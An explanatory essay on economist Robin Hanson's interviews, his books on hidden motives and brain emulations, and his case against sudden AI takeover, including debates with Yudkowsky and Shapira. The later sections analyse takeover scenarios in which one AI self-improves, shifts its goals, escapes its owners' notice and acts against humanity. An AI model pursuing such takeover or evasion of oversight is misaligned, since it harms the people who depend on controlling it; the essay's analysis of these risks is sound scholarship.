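# Robin Hanson's interviews on The Dissenter and his case against AI doom

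## What are the Dissenter interviews, and what is on record of them?

Robin Hanson, an American economist at George Mason University, is one of the longest-standing sceptics of the idea that artificial intelligence will suddenly take over the world and destroy humanity. Ricardo Lopes, from Portugal, interviews academics about their work on his podcast and YouTube channel, *The Dissenter*. Only one conversation between the two is on record. It lasts more than two and a half hours and deals with the unflattering motives behind everyday behaviour. Nothing in Lopes's published outline concerns AI. Hanson made his case about AI elsewhere, in essays, a book and a run of interviews that peaked in the spring of 2023.

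Hanson argues against *AI doom*, the view that advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. One route to doom is *foom*, in which a single AI system improves itself and goes very quickly from modest ability to power over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of both ideas, and much of what Hanson says about AI is a reply to him. *Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. An *AI pause* is a proposed halt to training more capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until their developers can show that they are safe.

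*Em*, Hanson's own term, is short for brain emulation and means a computer model of a scanned human brain that behaves as the original would. John Horgan, who interviewed Hanson in 2016 for Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, introduced him as an economist who foresees a world run by such emulations.

### Hanson's career

Hanson worked in computing before he became an economist. His university profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago and nine years as a research programmer at the aerospace company Lockheed and at NASA. He worked on AI, among other subjects, during those years, from 1984 to 1993. He then earned a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology. He was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks and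 the long-term future, until it closed in 2024.

Hanson is best known among economists for prediction markets, which he has worked on since 1988. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price estimates the event's probability. He was a principal architect of an early internal company market at the software firm Xanadu in 1990, and of the Foresight Exchange, which has run on the web since 1994. From 2001 to 2003 he worked on the Policy Analysis Market for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Newspapers nicknamed that project "terrorism futures", and his press list has 105 articles about it that mention him. He has also proposed futarchy, a form of government built on prediction markets.

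Two books from Oxford University Press brought him a wider audience. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what a society of ems might be like. *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which he wrote with Kevin Simler, is about hidden motives, the self-serving ones that people conceal from others and from themselves. He also coined the phrase "the Great Filter" for whatever keeps the universe from filling up with visible civilisations, and his most popular videos are mostly about it.

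### The Dissenter

Lopes started *The Dissenter* in early 2018. In the show notes, he describes his guests as experts and academics from fields ranging from the arts and philosophy to the social sciences and biology. He releases new interviews on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays, and reached #1294 in August 2026. Listeners pay for much of the show, and in an appeal that month he said he needed around $900 from monthly supporters.

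Each episode usually has one guest and covers one body of work, often a recent book. Lopes has interviewed the biologist Peter Richerson about cultural evolution, the sceptic Michael Shermer about the search for immortality and, in April 2024, a historian about the politics of the potato. Evolutionary accounts of human behaviour are a frequent subject, so Hanson's book on hidden motives fits the show well. AI comes up occasionally. Toward the end of a February 2019 episode, the philosopher Keith Frankish discussed whether AI could develop consciousness, and in summer 2023 Lopes interviewed two philosophers who write about AI, Luciano Floridi and Mark Coeckelbergh.

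### Episode #54

The full title of Hanson's episode is "Robin Hanson: The Elephant in the Brain, Selfishness and Prosociality, Social Progress". The Dissenter's *#54 Robin Hanson* (2019) is listed as 155 minutes long and dated 11 April 2019. The listed topics run from self-deception, bragging and conspicuous consumption through laughter, gossip, art, charity, education and medicine to capitalism and social progress. *The Age of Em* appears only in the lines that introduce the guest.

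The conversation almost certainly didn't take place on that date. Hanson's own press list, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, dates the interview to 2 August 2018, eight months earlier. The list has some typing errors (it dates one article to 1959), but this date is probably not one of them, because the entry sits in order between others from 1 and 6 August 2018. The episode number also suggests an earlier date, since Lopes had already reached #138 by February 2019.

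Lopes seems to have published first on YouTube and copied his older episodes to the podcast feed later. In mid-February 2019 he was adding #7, #8 and #9 to the feed, one a day, alongside new interviews. At that pace, allowing for some days off, he would have reached #54 in the first half of April. The conversation therefore took place in the months after *The Elephant in the Brain* came out, when Hanson was talking about the book on dozens of programmes, and more than four years before most of his recent interviews on AI.

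Lopes's notes for #54 are fuller than most. They have a paragraph of topics and 36 time links, each with a heading and the minute at which the subject begins. His 2024 notes have the paragraph but no links. The notes for #54 are good evidence that the conversation took place, of what Lopes considered its subjects, and of roughly how long each one lasted. Medicine gets ten minutes, under the heading "Conspicuous effort and waste in medicine". It is reasonable to infer that Hanson talked about medical care as a form of display, because his book does. The heading doesn't show which studies he cited, how much care he thought wasteful, or whether he qualified the claim when Lopes questioned it.

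Another heading, "The Dissenter strikes back on disagreeable ends", covers a little over three minutes near the start. Lopes presumably raised an objection there, but he didn't write down the objection or Hanson's answer. Anyone who wants to quote Hanson from this episode has to use the recording.

The absence of AI from the notes is harder to interpret. Lopes ends his list with "and related topics", and a passing remark about AI could easily have been left without a heading. A long discussion is much less likely, since no heading covers more than about twelve and a half minutes and each has a different subject. Hanson was discussing AI elsewhere at the time, but Lopes had invited him to talk about a different book. Hanson's press list includes a talk on "AI Skepticism" to an AI safety reading group in December 2018 and a discussion with the interviewer Adam Ford the following February about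 whether AI will "go foom".

There is no known interview from 2023 or 2024. Hanson's press list, which runs to the autumn of 2023, includes the show only once, and he does not appear in Lopes's episode lists for early 2023 (#731 to #749), spring (#750 to #769) or summer (#808 to #826). A later interview is possible, but none of Hanson's statements about AI has a documented source in *The Dissenter*.

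### The AI interviews of 2023 and 2024

Hanson also discussed AI risk often elsewhere in 2023. His press list has 23 entries under the heading of AI risk, all but one from that year. Some are news articles that quote him, and eight are conversations that took place between 3 and 15 May.

Part of the demand came from an interview that Yudkowsky gave early in the year to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, in which he held out almost no hope for humanity. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, admits in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that the interview took him aback. He was torn between Yudkowsky and Hanson, and brought Hanson onto his own podcast. Bankless had Hanson on in April, in an episode titled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong".

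The main conversations of the year are these, with dates from the press list:

| Date (2023) | Who questioned him | Where | A critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Richard Hanania | CSPI Podcast | Undecided |
| 17 April | David Hoffman and Ryan Adams | Bankless | No, though Yudkowsky had been an earlier guest |
| 3 May | Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts | AI Risk Convos | Yes, a mild one |
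| 9 May | Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI | AI Risk Convos | Yes |
| 10 May | Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI | Shtetl-Optimized, his blog | In part |
| 12 May | Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody could control a superintelligent AI | AI Risk Convos | Yes |
| 12 May | Nick Gillespie and Zack Weissmuller, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the other guest | Reason | Tallinn, yes: he supports a pause |
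| 17 August | Daniel Faggella | AI in Business | Unclear; the audience is business leaders |

During the year, and especially in May, Hanson argued with some of the better-informed defenders of the view he rejects. Those exchanges are more useful than a friendly interview for judging how well his arguments withstand criticism.

Written records of such conversations vary a good deal in detail. For the March interview, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) describes some of the reasoning as well as the topics, including the point that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly. Emerj (2023), Faggella's research company, lists the guest, the general subject and a date one day later than the one Hanson gives. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2022, is closer to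 Lopes's notes. Its time links show that Hanson spent about seven minutes on when to begin worrying about AI safety, but they don't include his answer. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI and four months later published a well-known call for a six-month pause.

A transcript is better than any of these, and AI Impacts has one from before the rush, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, which Asya Bergal and Robert Long recorded on 5 September 2019. It includes a summary by Hanson's hosts, who say he thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. Readers can check that summary against his own words.

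By 2024 Hanson was giving more of his attention to cultural drift, his name for change in a society's norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive. He discussed it in April on Jim Rutt's podcast, in *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024). The episode's description covers falling fertility and the convergence of elite culture around the world. In August he was the guest on Manifold's *Robin Hanson* (2024), advertised as covering prediction markets, the future of civilisation and polymathy.

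## What do The Elephant in the Brain and The Age of Em argue?

In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson and Simler argue that people gain from hiding their selfish motives from themselves. Hanson explained the argument at length in *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that came out four months before he spoke to Lopes. The transcript includes the reasoning that Lopes's notes leave out.

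### Why people would hide motives from themselves

The argument starts with norms. Hanson says other animals have usual ways of behaving, but humans have rules, and anyone who sees a violation is supposed to tell others and help stop it. Many of the rules concern motives, so people forgive an accidental blow but not a deliberate one. Most groups also disapprove of bragging. Yet people gain a great deal from *signalling*, which means acting to show others one's qualities or loyalties, often at some sacrifice. Someone who is showing off therefore needs an innocent explanation ready before anyone accuses them.

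Hanson thinks that producing such accounts is a large part of what the conscious mind does. He compares it to a press secretary explaining decisions that someone else made. His evidence comes from experiments about half a century ago on patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicated. Researchers could ask one hemisphere to make the patient stand up, then ask the other, which had not received the request, why the patient had stood. Patients gave a reason, such as wanting a Coke, when they should have said they didn't know. The experiments are good evidence that people can invent explanations without noticing, but much weaker evidence that healthy people do so often or that the inventions serve their interests.

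Hanson argues that people who really believe their noble reasons state them more convincingly than people who know their selfish motives and lie about them. The brain, he says, is not very modular, so what one part believes and feels tends to affect the rest and show in the tone of voice or the tilt of the head. Actors need long training to get around this, and the most reliable way to sell a bad product is to believe in it.

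Hanson argues that noble motives explain less of what people do than they like to admit, though he accepts that these motives are sometimes real. "The dog ate my homework" works as an excuse only because dogs sometimes do eat homework, and similarly, people do learn things at school and get well at the doctor's.

### Medicine

The last two thirds of the book cover ten areas of life. For each, the book gives the usual explanation of people's behaviour, some facts that don't fit it, and another motive that fits them better. Hanson expects the chapter on medicine to surprise readers most. Americans spent 18% of GDP on medicine at the time, and the usual explanation is that they wanted to be healthy. But regions where people get more medical care don't have healthier people on average. That comparison could mislead, since sicker places may buy more care, but randomised experiments avoid this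 problem. When researchers gave some people cheaper care than others, those people used more of it and were no healthier on average.

Exercise, sleep, air quality and social status are all strongly linked to health, but Hanson found over years of teaching health economics that people had little interest in policies to promote them. Patients also show surprisingly little interest in information about the quality of their care.

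He explains this by comparing medicine to a box of Valentine's chocolates. The giver buys enough to stand out from someone who cares less, regardless of how hungry the other person is. A bargain spoils the gift, which is why few people would thank a friend for finding them cheap surgery in Mexico. On this account, families buy care, and patients want to be seen receiving it, partly as proof that somebody would look after them.

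The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested instead that people may just be wrong about how well medicine works. Hanson replied that ignorance would make patients choose the wrong treatments, but wouldn't make them consistently choose too much. Wiblin then suggested an error that would lead to too much treatment. People see a doctor when they feel worst, and they credit the doctor when they improve, though most would have improved anyway. Hanson answered that this error would make people overspend on advisers of every kind, including romantic ones, and that they don't.

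That last reply is fairly weak. Romantic advisers lack the scientific standing of doctors, and insurers don't pay for their services. The experiments also show that people use more medical care when it costs them less. The evidence that extra care does little for average health is stronger than the evidence that people demand it because they want to show concern.

Wiblin also worried that signalling could explain anything. If people avoided doctors, someone could say they were afraid of looking weak. Hanson's reply is that details can distinguish between theories. The final year of high school or college raises pay about three times as much as other years do, though students learn no more in it. Signalling the ability to finish explains this better than learning does. But Hanson also uses the theory flexibly. He told Wiblin that young people are keener to give to charity because people form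 most of their relationships early in life. A month before, in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception*, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked why old people still send signals, for instance by going to the opera. Hanson said that they still need allies. Both statements may be true, but if signalling can explain both patterns, neither is strong evidence for it.

### What Lopes asked about

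Much of this appears in the time links for #54. The early links include "Rationalizations", then "Self-deception", "The interpreter module" and "Norms as rationalizations", the last three within about five minutes of one another. Hanson and Lopes very probably discussed the split-brain experiments, since "interpreter" is a common name for whatever produced the patients' explanations.

The segment "Charity, waste, and effective altruism" lasts eight and a half minutes. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. Hanson had told Wiblin and Harris that most donors show very little interest in that question. They rarely check whether a charity works, they split their gifts among several, and well-paid lawyers serve soup when their fees would pay for many more servers. He thinks donors want to show that they respond to suffering in front of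 them because this makes them attractive allies, whereas a friend who helps only the neediest person in the world will probably never help you.

The longest section of the episode is "Individual vs collective change". Hanson made suggestions for both in the earlier interview. For individuals, he recommends what he calls marginal charity. Suppose a developer would make the most profit from a 12-storey building, while 14 storeys would be best for everyone. Profit is nearly flat around its maximum, so a thirteenth storey costs the developer very little and still helps others. As the adjustment gets smaller, the cost shrinks faster than the benefit, so the ratio of benefit to cost rises without limit. Wiblin doubted that such small changes would add up to much.

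The collective problem led Hanson to the book. He had moved from physics to social science because large improvements to institutions seemed easy to find there, but then discovered that almost nobody adopts them. He concluded that reformers design schools for learning and clinics for health, while people mostly want something else from them.

### The em scenario

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) uses ordinary economics and other social science to work out the consequences of one assumption, that engineers can emulate human brains cheaply before they can build human-level AI in any other way. Emulation would require scanners that record a particular brain's cells and connections, models that reproduce how each type of cell responds to signals, and computers fast and cheap enough to run the result. Engineers wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, but without that understanding they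 couldn't redesign it much.

The transition to ems depends on which technology comes last. If computers come last, people will see ems coming and the transition will be broad, but if cell models come last, it will be narrow and take people by surprise. Hanson recommends speeding up work on cell models, presumably to make it less likely that they come last.

Wages fall because ems are easy to copy. Suppose running an em costs a dollar an hour and its work earns ten. Anyone who runs another copy makes nine dollars an hour, so people keep adding copies until competition brings the wage down to near a dollar. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people have agreed to scans and their copies compete for jobs, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth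 pushes wages down to subsistence. Econlib, an economics site, calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans but thinks it finally applies once people can copy minds like software. Humans in this world can't earn a living from work, though those who own assets get rich quickly. Governments could prevent this by restricting copying, but Hanson thinks they would need strong worldwide surveillance to do it.

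An em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times it. Hanson gives 1,000 times human speed as typical in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. If a person reacts in about a tenth of a second, an em at that speed reacts in a ten-thousandth, during which light travels 30 kilometres. The book calculates that two such ems can talk without a noticeable delay only within about 15 kilometres of each other, so most ems crowd into a few dense cities.

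Hanson also describes ems' marriages, religion, swearing and politics, usually by inferring from what humans do in similar conditions. Econlib (2016) disputes this inference, arguing that employers who can copy anyone will pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, which would make most of the human detail wrong. Hanson accepts part of this, since his ems work perhaps 12 hours a day and are as rare in ability as Olympic gold medallists. But he also expects the most productive people to be agreeable, religious and married. His conclusions about wages are more reliable than those about em culture because they depend only on cheap copying and competition.

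### Growth modes

Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* compares a monthly doubling with the present rate of about once every 15 years. At the monthly rate, an economy would grow almost 17-million-fold in two years. Hanson thinks faster thinking would contribute little to this growth. He thinks it matters more that factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, so a labour shortage would no longer hold back investment.

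One basis for the estimate is the time that factories today would need to produce their own mass in new equipment. The other is historical, and much older than the book. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of total world output over two million years, 54 data points in all, and fitted curves to them. He treated history as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. To join two modes, *x* and *y*, he used the formula (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*), in which a high value of *a* gives a sharp switch and a value near zero a slow one. Three modes fitted the data with an average error of 1.7%:

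| Mode | Output doubles every | Dominant from | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times (compared with growth in animal brain size) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The date for industry is so late because the formula makes that transition very gradual. If a fourth mode were faster than industry by any of these three ratios, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

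The range looks precise only because Hanson chose this formula. When he instead added four exponential curves, the fit was almost as good (1.8%), but the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. He also tested both formulas by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold, compared with forecasts of 35-fold from the sum and 22-fold from the formula he prefers.

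The early data are thin as well. For most of history, the output figures are inferred from population estimates. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the paper the main attempt to explore whether a faster mode might follow. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had also written a paper on such models, doubted that elaborate mathematics could add much to informal debate when the data are so bad. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another mode within a century, which is about as much as two or three past transitions can support. The paper also leaves open what would cause the next transition, a gap that ems fill.

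### Hidden motives and the fear of AI

In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview recorded about ten years after *The Age of Em* came out, Hanson says that evolution made people suspicious of rivals who live alongside them, even close cousins, and indulgent toward their descendants. In his view, people fear AI because they picture it as a rival, when they should picture it as a descendant. It would also be natural for him to attribute warnings of extinction to hidden motives, such as displaying loyalty or seeking status, but whether he has ever done so is an open question.

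Both explanations are evolutionary, but in this one Hanson doesn't accuse anyone of hiding a selfish aim. He thinks the fear is sincere but directed at the wrong kind of thing. Neither explanation could show that the fear is mistaken, since people also evolved to fear snakes, and some snakes are dangerous.

### Explosive growth without foom

Hanson's forecast that the economy will double every month is consistent with his view that foom is unlikely. He expects a whole economy of competing firms, cities and ems to speed up together, while foom requires one system to outrun all the others combined. In the growth paper, Hanson notes that many processes grow faster than the economy around them, and that almost all slow down when they reach the limits of its size. Very rarely, one transforms the economy instead, and overall growth speeds up to match. In the book, he applies the same idea to AI.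 He expects the em economy to double many times before human-level software appears, and thinks that software is then "quite unlikely to explode in one small place".

He still thinks past transitions support this. He told Info-Tech that when farming spread into a region, roughly half the new farmers were incomers and half were locals who had taken it up. Industry began in northern Europe and drew in most of the world. The rise of modern humans included the smallest share of people, about a tenth of the earlier population by his guess. He thinks a future in which six people out of eight billion come out ahead is far outside that range.

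The forecast is consistent but not reassuring. With monthly doublings, a group that starts six months before its rivals is 64 times their size when they begin. Industrial Britain's early start gave it a far smaller advantage because output then took decades to double. Such a lead seems most likely in Hanson's own scenario where cell models come last and the transition is narrow and unexpected. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the more basic objection that growth rates across economic eras show nothing about whether a single 100-megaton bomb could cause human extinction, and that it is unclear why they should show more about a single AI system.

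### Language models before ems

Hanson wrote in 2016 that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived. Language models now do a lot of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so this part of the forecast looks wrong or nearly wrong.

Hanson has not fully given up the forecast in The Age of Em. He told Info-Tech that ems still have a "substantial chance" of being the first human-level AI. He also defended the book by a much lower standard, saying that a future with even a 1% chance deserves one book in a hundred. He said ems are worth studying even if they don't come first, because an em would have a human mind, which people already know a great deal about, whereas language models could still develop in a vast number of ways.

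Hanson now fears that the age of em will come later than he had hoped. He blames cultural drift rather than language models, and expects it to make the present civilisation peak and decline before anyone builds an em. Other recent interviews add little on the comparison. The Cognitive Revolution advertises his comparison of human brains with language models and old software systems in *From Poetry to Programming*, but gives none of his conclusions. The description of Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models* (2025) mentions AI consciousness and prediction markets, but not ems.

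## Why does Hanson doubt that AI will suddenly take over?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom at length in 2008, when both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson's main objection has hardly changed since then. Foom requires several things to happen together, and he thinks each is unlikely given the history of technology.

### The chain of assumptions

In the scenario Hanson described to Hanania, one AI system that the rest of the world has barely noticed finds a way to improve itself. The gain is far larger than innovations usually bring, rivals don't catch up, and nobody notices in time to stop it. Meanwhile, its goals change to something unrelated to what its owners built it for, and it then acts on those goals against everyone else. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) had listed two more requirements earlier that month. The system must manage its own enormous internal coordination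 problems, and it must be an agent with its own plans, not just a tool.

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step times the probability of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened. The table shows two example calculations with made-up numbers, which come from neither Hanson nor his critics.

| Step | If the steps are unrelated | If earlier steps make later ones likelier |
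|---|---|---|
| One system finds a way to improve itself | 50% | 50% |
| The gain is far larger than usual | 20% | 20% |
| Rivals don't catch up | 40% | 80% |
| Nobody notices in time | 30% | 70% |
| Its aims change | 40% | 60% |
| It acts against everyone and wins | 50% | 90% |
| **All six** | **0.24%** | **3.0%** |

In the middle column, each step has at least a one in five chance of happening, but the chance that they all happen is about one in 400.

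Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and largely shares Yudkowsky's view, debated Hanson for two hours in July 2024. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira (2024) calls this way of arguing a known trick, because anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. He could make survival look unlikely in the same way, by listing things it might require, such as excellent security at the labs and regulators who call a halt at the right moments. Hanson replied that if the steps tend to happen together, a critic has to name the underlying event that links them.

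For Shapira, the link is the growth itself. If a system has improved by orders of magnitude and has aims that conflict with human values, it is not much more surprising that monitoring also failed. This is a good objection, and it raises the total in the table about twelvefold. But it works only once the growth is well under way. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira's 2023 reply to Hanson, pointed out that a system's superhuman intelligence can't explain why its owners missed the growth that produced it. Another commenter answered that they could easily miss it, because developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would halt a training run when one appeared.

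Linking the steps also doesn't make an enormous gain more likely. If that step had a probability of 80%, the total in the right-hand column would be 12%. Most of Hanson's other arguments are about this step.

### What "less than 1%" refers to

In March 2023, Hanania asked Hanson how likely it was that Yudkowsky is "completely right and our heads will explode sometime in the near future". Hanson said less than 1%, which is his best-known estimate. When Hanania asked whether it was less than 0.1%, Hanson didn't give another number and instead discussed when people should work on the problem.

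The estimate therefore covers only Yudkowsky's scenario happening soon, not every way humans might lose control to machines. In the same interview, Hanson said he expected artificial descendants, probably with values quite different from ours, to replace humans "relatively soon".

In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira compares Hanson's figure with his own, which is around 50%. They disagree sharply, but their figures may not describe the same event. Shapira says his case for doom doesn't depend on a particular speed. Even a rise over years or decades would be fast enough, he says, if people couldn't align the system or keep up with it. The six-step chain alone would reach 50% only if its steps averaged 89%.

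### How lumpy is progress?

*Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Hanson gave AI Impacts an example of why it matters so much. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will arrive in a single jump at an unpredictable time, it has a half-percent chance of arriving next year, which he agrees is high enough to justify doing something now. If it will come from many small advances and researchers are only halfway there, the chance that it arrives next year is close to zero.

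Hanson bases his view that innovation is mostly not lumpy partly on citations. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the distribution looks much the same across fields. He also points to records of the best locomotives since about 1800. Their speed and energy efficiency rose fairly steadily, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

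Large ideas also tend to need many small ones before they become useful. Hanson told Hanania that the ancient Greeks knew steam could exert force but lacked the other parts of a working engine. People imagined mobile phones long before chips and radio towers were cheap enough to make the phones a viable business.

Citations are a rough guide at best, since they measure how much researchers use a paper, not how much it improves a machine. The locomotive record is better evidence, but Yudkowsky's argument is about a technology that could design better versions of itself, which locomotives can't do. Hanson answers that people already use code to improve code whenever that is the cheapest way forward. Investors put money wherever improvement costs least, until a further dollar earns about the same everywhere. The growth rate we see already includes this feedback, so a sudden acceleration would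 require somebody to find a much easier way of doing something important. This argument is persuasive while AI assists human researchers, but less so once AI can replace them, because past growth rates don't include the effect of that replacement.

Yudkowsky's reply in 2008, as Shapira relays it, was to sort past advances into three levels:

- the main process that does the optimising, such as natural selection, the human brain or, in future, a general AI
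- improvements to how that process works, such as sex, writing and science
- particular inventions, such as the light bulb, the car and farming

Shapira concludes from this that economic history is a poor guide to foom. The human brain stayed about the same throughout the eras Hanson measures, but an AI that redesigns itself would change the process at the top of the list.

Hanson doesn't accept the ranking. He thinks culture belongs beside natural selection, because humans differed from other animals in their ability to notice what others did, work out which parts were worth copying, and copy them successfully. He says a brain a quarter of the size might have managed this. Shapira finds this baffling, since an ape that could copy physicists very well still wouldn't invent relativity. Hanson also holds that the spread of inventions usually matters more for growth than invention itself, and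 Shapira uses this against him, arguing that an idea could spread inside one giant AI in under a millisecond.

That last point is strong, and Hanson's historical evidence can't settle it, because every society he studied had to pass ideas between separate brains. He told AI Impacts that he would give more weight to a single large breakthrough if someone showed him important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains, or more examples of one big innovation transforming a system's performance.

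### Firms as superhuman agents

Hanson thinks people already live among superintelligences. A large firm such as Walmart can do far more than any individual, has goals, and tries to improve itself, but it improves slowly. A firm with 100,000 employees doesn't grow 100,000 times as fast as one person would. Hanson also told Hanania that twice as many researchers wouldn't produce twice as much economic growth, and concluded that researchers who worked twice as fast wouldn't either, because they would still have to try things out and get ideas from elsewhere.

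Firms use their abilities against ordinary people all the time, and they are much better at designing advertisements than customers are at resisting them. Customers still do tolerably well, which Hanson attributes to competition among firms. He asked Shapira why competition among AIs shouldn't work similarly.

Shapira answers that firms are only mildly superintelligent, since a company that tried to overthrow a government would still depend on the brains of its staff. He has in mind something that can copy itself a billion times, with each copy better than the best human at everything. Hanson's comparison with firms is weak because it doesn't account for this copying. Walmart can't duplicate its best manager, and in Hanson's own book the em economy grows so fast because copying workers is cheap.

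Hanson replied that there would be billions of AIs at similar levels. He made the same point to Hanania about finance. An AI can't take over the stock market by being first, because many hedge funds already use AI. It would have to be vastly better than the others, which brings back the assumption of an enormous gain.

### Specific tools and specific knowledge

In 2011 Hanson wrote "The Betterness Explosion", a short parody in which somebody discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including theories of betterness, and soon rules the world. His point is that "better" sums up what people want and isn't a single property that anyone can increase directly. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is often used the same way, as a summary of many abilities that people have to improve separately.

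Hanson takes part of the argument from Douglas Lenat, an early AI researcher who arranged knowledge in a hierarchy from the abstract to the specific. The manager of a coal plant uses some thermodynamics, but also has to know where the pipes run and which employees are reliable. General insights are each worth more because they apply more widely, but Hanson thinks most useful knowledge is specific. He told Hanania that companies trying to adopt AI often found they had too little data for it, and would have done better with a simple method such as linear regression. An AI trying to gain power would have to learn how the world works from people who already knew, or by trial and error, which is slow.

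Nanotechnology often comes up in foom stories because it seems to avoid this delay. A tank factory takes years to build, but a machine that could place every atom precisely could copy itself very quickly. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in the 1980s that physics allows such machines, but nobody has built one. Believers in a rapid takeover suppose that a clever enough AI could design one by calculation alone. If it needed years of laboratory trials, its owners and rivals would have time to react.

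Language models have made part of this argument look dated. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness abilities that come from one much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Developers don't have to build each tool separately, as Hanson's picture suggests they must. But this process works because the data contain a huge amount of specific knowledge, and it doesn't supply knowledge that nobody has recorded. Hanson seems to have been wrong about how engineers would produce broad ability, but he may still be right that acting in the world requires a lot of detailed learning.

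### Clever agents and their principals

A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal can't fully check. Some people who worry about AI expect this problem to become disastrous when the agent is much cleverer than the principal. Hanson replies that economists know several conditions that make the problem worse, and the agent's intelligence isn't one of them. He told Hanania that most people hiring a driver or an assistant would prefer a clever one, even though that person could cheat them more skilfully.

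In 2019 he used this argument against Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had written a post describing a gradual loss of control to AI. Hanson told AI Impacts that Christiano said he hadn't been describing an agency problem and was worried about a redistribution of wealth. This puzzled Hanson, who had thought agency was the whole point of the post.

The economic research is a reason to doubt that cleverness alone makes agents harmful. But it can't show much about agents far more capable than everyone who might restrain them, because economists have only studied people and organisations, which courts and police can usually restrain.

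Hanson relies on such restraints himself. He says that someone choosing a country to retire to should care more about whether the people there obey the law than about whether they share the retiree's values. He also thinks the worst fears depend on there being only one powerful AI. Yudkowsky has imagined an AI that is told to make an exact copy of a strawberry and destroys the world in the process. Hanson says that if there were a million equally capable AIs, each would have to make its strawberry without angering all the others.

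Shapira gave his grandfather's family, Jews in Poland, as an example of people the law stopped protecting. Hanson agreed that laws can change suddenly. He wants humans and AIs to share legal, financial and political systems, so that AIs have ties to humans and less reason to turn on them. Shapira also mentioned horses, which stopped sharing in economic growth once people no longer needed them for transport. Competition among AIs may well keep any one of them from taking everything, but it gives humans much less assurance if they have little left to offer.

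Hanson also doubts that AIs need to be agents. In 2023 he told Hanania that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools, and that anyone who worried about AIs with goals could use tools instead. Developers have since chosen to build AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the assumption that AIs will be agents is better supported now than when he described it.

### Are jobs the right thing to track?

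When Shapira asked what would make him worry about rapid extinction, Hanson said he would watch the automation of jobs. If AI started taking over job tasks clearly faster, the revenue of the companies that supply it should rise too, and he would then look closely at where the acceleration was happening. By this measure, he thought human-level AI might be a century away. He said it was "not at all crazy" to think humans would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100.

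Shapira tracks how many kinds of task AI can do and how well it does them. He pointed to self-driving cars, which could drive in more and more of the San Francisco Bay Area while displacing few drivers. He thinks it will be too late by the time job figures change. He compares humanity to tigers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, which might notice human growth speeding up but would need hundreds of thousands of years to adapt genetically.

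Hanson answered that tigers had no councils to watch for threats and coordinate a response. He expects the next acceleration to take about five years, which would leave time to notice it. He also admitted that an observer who tracked mammals as a whole, rather than large primates, might have missed the rise of humans.

That admission matters because job figures have the same limitation. They would show an acceleration across the economy, which is what Hanson expects. But if a developer used a system mainly for its own research, the system could become much more capable while taking very few jobs. Hanson and Shapira disagree about this case. Hanson's measure is good for judging when AI will transform work, but poor as the only warning of foom.

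### What the evidence of 2026 adds

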